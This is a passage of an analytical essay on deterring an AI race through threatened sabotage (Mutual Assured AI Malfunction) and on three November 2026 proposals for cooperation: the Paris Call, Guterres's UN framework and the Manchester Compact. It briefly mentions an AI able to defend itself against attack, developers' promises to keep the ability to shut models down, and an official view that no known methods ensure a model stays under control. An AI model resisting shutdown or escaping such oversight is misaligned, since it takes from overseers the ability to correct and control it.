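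A government's rivals might secretly corrupt its AI training runs, hack its data centres or, as a last resort, bomb them. A government that expects this has less reason to start a race. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the cold war's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers. It gives defenders an easier option than imitation, because a country that can't build the best AI may still be able to sabotage a rival's.

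The threat works only if rivals can tell what the other side is building. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a superintelligence or answering customers' questions. A breakthrough might also be a better algorithm that runs on existing chips. Hendrycks and colleagues count spying on rival projects among the "wicked problems" of AI, which have no purely technical solution.

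Even good spies would raise many false alarms if dangerous projects were rare. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is making a bid for dominance, and that spies would detect such a bid 90 per cent of the time but also raise the alarm in 10 per cent of the years without one. Only about a third of the alarms would be real, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a country that was not bidding for dominance.

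It is also unclear what should trigger an attack. Mutual assured destruction deters the use of nuclear weapons, which everybody would notice. But AI improves gradually, so a state could approach superintelligence in steps that each seemed too small to be worth a war. A rival that wanted to stop it would have to set a limit and convince everyone that it would enforce that limit. If the limit was vague, a state might cross it without realising, and then mistake the resulting sabotage for the start of a larger attack.

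Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest agreeing in advance on how a confrontation would escalate, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. These measures would make the arrangement safer, but a country that lets rivals look inside its data centres is accepting much of the inspection that the Soviet Union refused.

The attack must also come at the right moment. An early attack looks like unprovoked aggression, but if the attacker waits too long, the rival may have an AI that can defend itself. Suppose a project would normally take two years to get from the first clear warning to a decisive advantage. If AI made the research ten times faster, rivals would have about ten weeks to notice, decide and act.

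Sabotage may only delay a determined country. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger secret programme to enrich uranium. After an attack on a data centre, researchers would still have their knowledge and probably copies of the model stored elsewhere. Governments may also decide not to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States didn't attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

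At best, the threat of sabotage removes only a defender's reason to match a rival's bid for superintelligence. A small country without the means to attack would have to hope that a stronger one acted for it. Even the great powers would go on competing, since *Superintelligence Strategy* also advises them to adopt AI weapons and make their own chips. They would also compete to improve their sabotage and to protect their data centres from it.

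### The Paris Call, the UN and the Manchester Compact

Within three weeks in November 2026, international leaders proposed three plans for cooperation on AI, all much more modest than Baruch's.

| | Who had joined by early December | What was binding | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Paris Call** | Nine governments and nine companies | Nothing in law | Evaluation results that signatories publish, and some outside tests |
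| **Guterres's UN framework** | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |
| **Manchester Compact** | Nobody besides Britain, which proposed it | Nothing yet | Nothing yet |

President Macron of France hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gave the first list of signatories, with six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The next day the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but no longer listed Sakana AI, a Japanese company. According to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

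The signatories promise to develop common ways of evaluating models, publish non-sensitive findings and warn one another about serious incidents. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training. Qualifications weaken these promises considerably. Developers will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", in line with existing arrangements. They must meet the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, so a government with weak standards requires little of them.

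The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) sets no penalties, deadlines or common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said it lacked teeth. The Élysée's version and the Dutch version name verification among the urgent priorities, but the Canadian version leaves the word out. The Paris Call relies on independent evaluators but creates no body to inspect developers that refuse them. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least made the same promises. But if either slowed down to make a model safer, nothing in the Paris Call would stop Google, Meta or a Chinese developer from overtaking it.

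António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wants an arrangement with more members. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, he asked countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

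He told the Security Council the next day that countries also needed common methods to evaluate and verify the risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In the same speech he asked for a legally binding agreement on autonomous weapons, whereas a "framework" for the most capable AI systems might or might not be binding.

The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, which is meant to give all countries the same evidence. Shared evidence could help if governments are racing because they disagree about the danger, but a government could accept the evidence and keep racing. If the framework relied on the Security Council for enforcement, the United States and China could each veto action against themselves, which is the power Baruch tried to remove.

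The American government has so far preferred a lighter approach. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement mainly about self-regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so he will not be there to press his proposal.

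Britain proposed a "Manchester Compact" on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, says that Prime Minister Andy Burnham will use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek it. The compact would have four guardrails. The first three are that people should be able to tell when an AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The fourth, that the public should be confident that AI is a force for good, is too vague to verify.

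The G20 includes both the United States and China, so a compact that all its members accepted would reach much further than the Paris Call, but getting them to accept one will be difficult. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing" and lists American reservations and Chinese ambitions among the obstacles. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain itself will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so Britain could regulate one leading developer without waiting for other countries, though it may fear that the work would move abroad.

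Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which would help those that can't evaluate a model themselves. But the institute's leaders told Burnham that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always behaves as its developers want (Faisal 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Inspectors can't yet certify that a company's next model will stay under control, though they can check whether the company ran its tests and reported the results honestly.

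Violations would also be harder to recognise in AI than a forbidden enrichment plant is, because a large data centre is an ordinary business asset. Advanced chips may be the nearest substitute. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to know where these chips are, mainly to keep them from terrorists and rogue states, and an international inspectorate could use the same records to look for undeclared projects. But to learn what the chips were doing, it would need access to the most valuable secrets of companies and governments. Manes's objection would apply to an inspectorate with that much access, and Carlsmith has the same worry about limits on competition.

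The Manchester Compact would make restraint easier to see if developers reported honestly and gave independent experts access. That matters to a company or state that would hold back if it knew its rivals were doing the same. But the compact's four guardrails don't limit how powerful a model may be or how quickly anyone may build it, so every member could keep its promises and still race.
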